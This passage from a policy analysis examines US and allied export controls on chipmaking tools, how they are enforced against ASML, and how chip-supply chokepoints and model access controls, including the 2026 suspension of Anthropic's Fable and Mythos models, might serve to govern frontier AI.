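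The United States could lose some of that cooperation. If the Netherlands and Japan have been limiting servicing informally, as CSIS suggests, they could end those limits. They could also share less intelligence about Chinese buyers or decline to add new tools to their export control lists. None of this would break a published rule, so Washington might not notice for some time.

CSIS thinks the bill's most immediate commercial risk is in memory chips. Demand from AI data centres has caused a severe shortage. Prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and data centres are forecast to take 70% of the world's memory that year. CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML. If they lost access to its machines and engineers, they would make less memory, and buyers everywhere would compete for a smaller supply.

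That risk is real, but CSIS doesn't estimate how large it is. Samsung's and SK hynix's existing Chinese factories would be exempt from the countrywide controls, and CXMT's output would probably fall gradually. A supporter could add that the controls are partly meant to limit CXMT, the company most likely to supply Huawei with the high-bandwidth memory it lacks for AI chips. CXMT's factories help relieve a shortage in the West, but they could also relieve a more important one in China. How someone weighs these two effects depends on how much they value delaying Huawei.

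The government may also lack the people to carry out the law. Within 60 days BIS and the State Department would need an inventory of every covered tool, component and factory. Three months later they would have to judge whether several countries' unpublished licensing practices had the same effect as American ones. BIS has fewer experienced negotiators than before, so it might certify allies' controls too easily, or impose controls on allies whose rules it had misread.

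The EU has no equivalent of BIS, either. Member states enforce their own controls, so Washington would have to assess each state separately, and China could retaliate against individual states. CSIS singles out the Netherlands, whose manufacturers depend on Chinese imports.

An ally may refuse because it wants the sales or because it doubts that they are dangerous. Compulsion works reasonably well in the first case. In the second, it may get companies to comply, but the ally's officials will have little reason to look for violations, much as Japan accepted Toshiba's denials in 1986.

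### Enforcing the rules against ASML

Estimates of what ASML would lose vary widely. In October, IO+ estimated that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk, nearly everything ASML sells in China. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, expects the proposed controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, about half the share that now comes from China. ASML could survive either loss, but it could not build its machines without American light sources.

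The original bill gives officials a way to use those light sources without cutting ASML off, by restricting the "end-uses of essential components" already under American jurisdiction. Cymer could then keep shipping lasers from San Diego for machines bound for Taiwan or Arizona, but not for those bound for SMIC. As long as ASML respected the condition, American chip production would not suffer.

If ASML broke the condition, perhaps because a European law forbade it to comply, BIS could stop all shipments from Cymer. But that would also disrupt the factories that make Nvidia's chips and delay new factories in the United States. Limiting the ban to DUV light sources would not solve this, since those factories need DUV machines too.

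Fines are a more credible threat. ASML has staff, buildings and customers in the United States. The country provided about 16% of its revenue in 2025, or roughly €5 billion, according to CSIS. Washington could fine the company more than it earned from a forbidden sale and still let it buy parts. It could also bring cases against individual managers, who might still want to travel to the United States.

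ASML would therefore probably obey, whatever the Dutch government thought of the law. European companies could defy Washington in 1982 because they could finish their contracts without American help, at least for a while, but ASML needs new American parts for each machine it builds. The United States has much less power over the Dutch government. It can't make Dutch customs officers inspect shipments more carefully or ministers restrict the next important tool before American officials have heard of it.

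## What does this record suggest for governing frontier AI?

The United States and its allies restrict chipmaking tools to hold back China. Several researchers have proposed using the same supply chain to govern frontier AI everywhere, including in the countries that control the supply. Their plans would require the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to do more than refuse some Chinese orders, and the history of the tool controls gives a fair idea of which of these demands would be hard to meet.

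### Plans that rest on the chip supply chain

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that would build on one another. Governments would begin by requiring any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) to announce each training run in advance. Regulators might later approve runs, audit data centres and decide which models a company could release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would check each country's regulatory system against a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without a certified system could not import the best AI chips. The United States and its allies might also train frontier models in a joint public-private project.

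Access to chips is the reward for taking part at every stage. Belfield thinks the threat of losing that access could work because so few companies make what AI needs. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing ever more computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if they didn't.

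Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a more drastic case, in which governments decide they must stop frontier development altogether. They would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres, record where each new chip went, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Governments that only want to slow or steer AI would need most of the same controls. To keep a halt possible, Barnett wants governments to sell chipmaking tools only to countries likely to accept verification later. Export officials, who now ask whether a buyer might help a foreign military, would also have to ask whether the buyer's government would one day admit inspectors.

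An agreement of either kind needs a way to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose counting them as they leave the factory and tracking them from there, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km from the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply from somewhere else.

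Most of the other methods Scher and Thiergart discuss need years of research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that the meters would take another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. China probably won't be making chips in large numbers with its own EUV machines by then, but it could be using its own immersion machines, and nobody outside China could make those factories build the meters into their chips.

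In the plans above, the allies mostly help the United States, but they could also use their position to bargain with it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that European countries should work with Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada to show that they are as necessary to AI as the companies building it. It notes that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It recommends joint purchasing, shared testing standards and new data centres, but does not propose that anyone withhold tools.

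| Plan | What supplier countries would have to do |
|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Refuse advanced chips to countries without certified regulation, and presumably refuse them the tools to make their own |
| Joint allied project (Belfield) | Supply chips to shared, secure sites, and perhaps give up rival national projects |
| Option to halt AI (Barnett) | Sell tools only where verification is likely, and record where every new AI chip goes |
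| Verified agreements (Scher and Thiergart) | Open factories to monitoring, prevent smuggling, and later build tracking into chips |
| Middle-power bargaining (AI Frontiers) | Coordinate with one another and make their importance to American AI companies plain |

### How the plans compare with the tool controls

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have never publicly agreed on what the tool controls are for. American rules single out China, while Dutch and Japanese ministers call theirs country-neutral. Belfield's chips agreement might suit the allies better in this respect, because it would apply the same test to every country. Barnett's ban would be much harder to agree on, because governments would have to act on a danger before a model had demonstrated it. Middle powers that wanted to bargain with the United States would have to agree that dependence on American AI is a threat,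 and Japan might be reluctant to say so.

AI rules would also need updating much faster than tool rules. Almost eleven months passed between the American controls of October 2022 and the Dutch rule on immersion machines. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall over those 0.9 years by these factors:

- at a factor of 3 a year: 3^0.9 ≈ 2.7
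- at a factor of 60 a year: 60^0.9 ≈ 40

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ in that time, or to 2.5 × 10²⁴ in the faster case, to keep the same models out of reach. If members had to wait three years, as they sometimes do for an addition to the Wassenaar list, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 27 even at the slower rate. Location checks and chip registries would become outdated more slowly, because better algorithms don't change how inspectors count chips.

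The allies have no regular way to share the cost of lost sales. Belfield's plan would reward countries with access to chips, but the companies that lost sales would not be the ones that gained. ASML, for instance, would give up customers in uncertified countries, while AI developers elsewhere in Europe got the chips. Tracking is cheaper because suppliers could keep selling. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Middle powers trying to put pressure on American AI could face far higher costs. ASML made 71% of its sales outside China in 2025, many of them to the factories that supply American AI companies.

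Checking compliance has been a weak point of the tool controls, even though the machines are large and few. It would probably be harder for AI chips, which are small and number in the millions. Ansari notes that today's export controls include no way to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale. Huawei's 2.9 million dies from TSMC show that a supplier can be deceived even about who the buyer is. Physical inspections would help, but they require much more openness than governments have accepted. The Dutch foreign ministry will not even publish how many export licences it refuses. Barnett points to a more encouraging precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

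An ally that left the tool controls could start selling at once, and the main deterrents are American threats and favours. A country that left a chips agreement would lose its supply of new chips but keep the ones it already had. That loss is a strong deterrent only while no outsider sells comparable chips, so it would weaken if China began exporting them in quantity. A country could also stockpile chips before leaving. Barnett expects some governments to do this if they see a ban coming, and Chinese chipmakers stockpiled tools before several of the tool rules. The plans offer no good remedy if the United States itself wants to leave, since it designs the chips and hosts most of the leading developers.

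### Denying a rival and restraining one's own side

All the chip controls the allies have adopted so far deny technology to other countries. No ally has yet used a chip chokepoint to make its own companies, or America's, develop AI more carefully. The success of the EUV ban is therefore weak evidence that the same countries could enforce limits on themselves.

The politics of limiting frontier AI in general would be different. The United States wanted the controls meant to hold back China, paid part of the cost and put pressure on governments that hesitated. With general limits on frontier AI, many of the companies affected would be American. The allies would need Washington's consent, or would have to act against its wishes and without the American threats and exemptions that have kept the tool controls together.

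Dutch regulation requires a licence to export EUV machines anywhere outside the EU, so a minister could hold up a delivery to Taiwan or Arizona as well as one to China. The minister would have to justify this on grounds of public security or human rights, and the danger of an AI disaster might qualify.

A refusal would act slowly because chipmakers would keep the machines they had. To use invented growth rates, suppose it cut the growth of AI chip production from 40% a year to 10%. After two years, production would be 1.1² = 1.21 times its starting level instead of 1.4² = 1.96 times, or 38% lower. Even a cut that large would not stop a training run that had already begun. The refusal would also hurt buyers of phones and cars, whose chips come from some of the same factories, and the United States could respond by cutting off ASML's supply of American light sources.

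The chokepoint could be more useful for tracking chips than for refusing sales. If the United States and China both agreed to limit AI training, suppliers could keep selling to both and report where each chip went. Suppliers would be less tempted to cheat than in the models of lost sales, because accurate reporting would lose them little income.

But denying chips to China now could make it harder to count them later. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement. That is true while the controls hold. If they also push China to build its own supply chain, a later agreement would have to cover Chinese toolmakers and chip factories that no ally can inspect or influence. Barnett imagines an agreement between Washington and Beijing, with each bringing in its own allies. If China had its own supply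 chain by then, Beijing would need allied chips less and so have less reason to accept inspections in return for them.

### When the chokepoint is American

American companies build the leading frontier models, so for AI the allies are mostly customers. In October 2026, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* described American control over these models as a "de facto" licensing system. The system began with an executive order that June calling for a voluntary framework. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a company can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

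The order rules out compulsory licensing, which, according to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed without a statute. Yet critics think the administration has come close to imposing licensing in practice. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but had not published it when Conner wrote, so allied governments could not tell which models it covered or whether an American company could still show them a model before release.

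#### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration had tried to set open, detailed rules for the whole world. In January 2025, a week before it left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely.
- Most other countries had national limits of about 50,000 leading chips each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.
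- China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off.

The rule also restricted where approved cloud companies could put their chips. A company from a top-tier country that wanted a general authorisation had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

The same rule contained the first American export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would not have restricted even a strong model if the developer had published the weights.

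BIS had exempted 33 countries from its rule on chipmaking tools only six weeks earlier. The chip rule put 17 of them, including Switzerland and 15 EU members, in its middle tier. It put South Korea and Taiwan in its top tier, even though the tool rule had not exempted them. Washington seems to have judged countries separately for each product, so being a trusted partner on tools did not guarantee access to AI. AI Frontiers notes that the chip rule split western Europe from much of eastern Europe, although the EU is a single market.

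The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* advised companies to plan for the Trump administration to keep much of the rule, because the geopolitical threats behind it had not changed with the president. In May 2025, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Allied governments and companies had by then spent four months preparing for the rule. The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several forms it might take, from stricter licensing worldwide to controls aimed only at places where smugglers were active.

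#### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

The first control on AI models that Washington enforced came without preparation. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The directive was believed to be the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

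The letter did not say what the danger was. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It described the technique as narrow and said it had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no assessment of its own. The company said it would accept a government power to block unsafe models if Congress created a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

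AI Frontiers predicted that the ban would be short because the order locked foreign researchers out of the models they were helping to develop. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 first to a limited group that officials had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

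The cut-off came just before a G7 summit in Evian, France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Fortune's report from Ireland (2026). A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, Euronews (2026) reported. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which officially advises France on digital policy, treated the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

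AI Frontiers quotes Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that Europe was "better off without these models" because of the cybersecurity risk. It argues in response that defenders need the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that run water and power systems, were using Mythos to do this.

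At Evian, G7 representatives and Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, discussed a plan to let selected "trusted partners" keep access to the best American models despite the ban. One diplomat told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Emmanuel Macron, the French president, also discussed the idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). The leaders ended the summit by promising closer coordination on advanced AI. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that they were still working out the scheme.

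A trusted-partner scheme would resemble the exemption for 33 countries. In each case, the United States claims authority over everyone and then exempts its allies, who depend on its goodwill to stay exempt. But the Netherlands and Japan can offer controls that the United States cannot easily replace in return for their exemption. In June, the allies had nothing comparable to offer for access to Fable. They asked for it back and talked about building alternatives.

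#### Who may test a model first?

Britain has more to offer than most customers because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, by agreement with the developers. The institute worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the institute received them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

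The reversal suggests that expertise can earn an ally a place in the process, though neither article establishes why the White House changed its mind. Britain is still in a weaker position than the Netherlands, which can block the export of an ASML machine by refusing a licence. British testers see a model only if an American company shows it to them and Washington doesn't object.

### Where the comparison fails

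Model weights are a file that can be copied, unlike a lithography machine, which can be in only one place and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte. Someone could copy that much data over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, and the owner might not notice because the original would still be there.

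If ASML shipped a machine to the wrong customer, governments could still cut off parts and servicing. But if a dangerous model leaked, Barnett points out, its owner could not prove to another country that every copy was gone. Restricting chips at that point would not help much, because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train a frontier model but only a few to run one copy. Chip controls therefore work best before training, when the developer still needs a huge number of chips, either in one place or in several places working together.

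Frontier AI also differs in its number of suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build frontier models, so restricting one company's models leaves customers with close substitutes. According to AI Frontiers, Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities, while Fable was unavailable. The American government could restrict all three companies at once, so the United States has a chokepoint that no single firm has. But buyers could then turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese and only some months behind, which makes the American chokepoint weak for most uses. It is stronger for a bank or a power company that needs the best model to defend its software.

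Open weights also weaken the plans for control through chips. Once a model is published, neither its developer nor any government can recall the copies, as Khawam notes. If the open models are six months behind, a rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of the leading American models keeps it from the public for about six months, unless Chinese developers withhold it too. The allies' chip controls may lengthen that gap by making training harder in China, but they don't let the allies decide what Chinese companies publish.

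In one way, a government has more power over a model than over a machine. Anthropic turned off Fable for users worldwide within hours, whereas Chinese factories could probably run their lithography machines for a long time without ASML's engineers. A government has this power only while the model stays on the company's servers. The power also makes mistakes more harmful. A wrongly refused export licence affects one buyer, but hundreds of millions of people, Americans included, lost access to a product because of a vague letter about foreign nationals.

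### Does sharing control make rules last?

The best argument for involving allies is that Washington has quickly reversed itself when acting alone. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on reporting large training runs, about 15 months after it was signed. The Diffusion rule lasted four months, and the ban on Fable and Mythos lasted 19 days. By contrast, the Dutch and Japanese tool controls of 2023 are still in force, and both governments have added to them. A president who wanted to end those controls would have to persuade two other governments to change their laws.

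The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the American tool controls have also lasted. Both parties in Congress support keeping advanced chips from China, but they don't agree on regulating American AI companies. Shared control may have helped the tool rules survive, but those rules also had a more popular aim.

Allies may also accept a rule more readily if they helped to write it. Many of their complaints in June were about being cut off without warning or consultation, and a government could object to that even if it agreed that some models are too dangerous to release. Belfield expects a joint allied project to seem more legitimate, and less threatening to others, than a race between national projects or private companies. Countries outside the alliance might disagree. China could object to a group of rich democracies training the best models and deciding who may buy chips, much as it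 already objects to export controls.

Having more than one government check the evidence has a practical benefit. The British institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the June order, so it could have told the Commerce Department how serious the reported weakness was. A second opinion might have prevented the ban or better justified it.

The main argument against sharing control is that it slows decisions. Every delay in the tool controls gave Chinese factories time to buy more machines, and a company that expected a limit on training could hurry to finish a run before the limit took effect. If a model on sale really could help someone attack a power grid, a government would want to switch it off that evening, as the United States did with Fable, and explain the decision to its allies afterwards.

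Vetoes add to the delay. The network of AI safety institutes that Belfield would build on has 11 members, counting the EU's AI Office as one. Suppose that each would approve a given update to the rules with probability 0.9, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 11 approve is:

0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

If eight votes were enough, the chance would be about 98%. Russia's ability to block additions to the Wassenaar list shows how much a single veto can matter, although a group of allies would presumably agree more often. Majority voting would help most with technical changes, such as lowering a limit on training as algorithms improve. It would help less with refusing exports, because the outvoted government would still have to enforce the decision, and for some machines it might be the only government able to do so.
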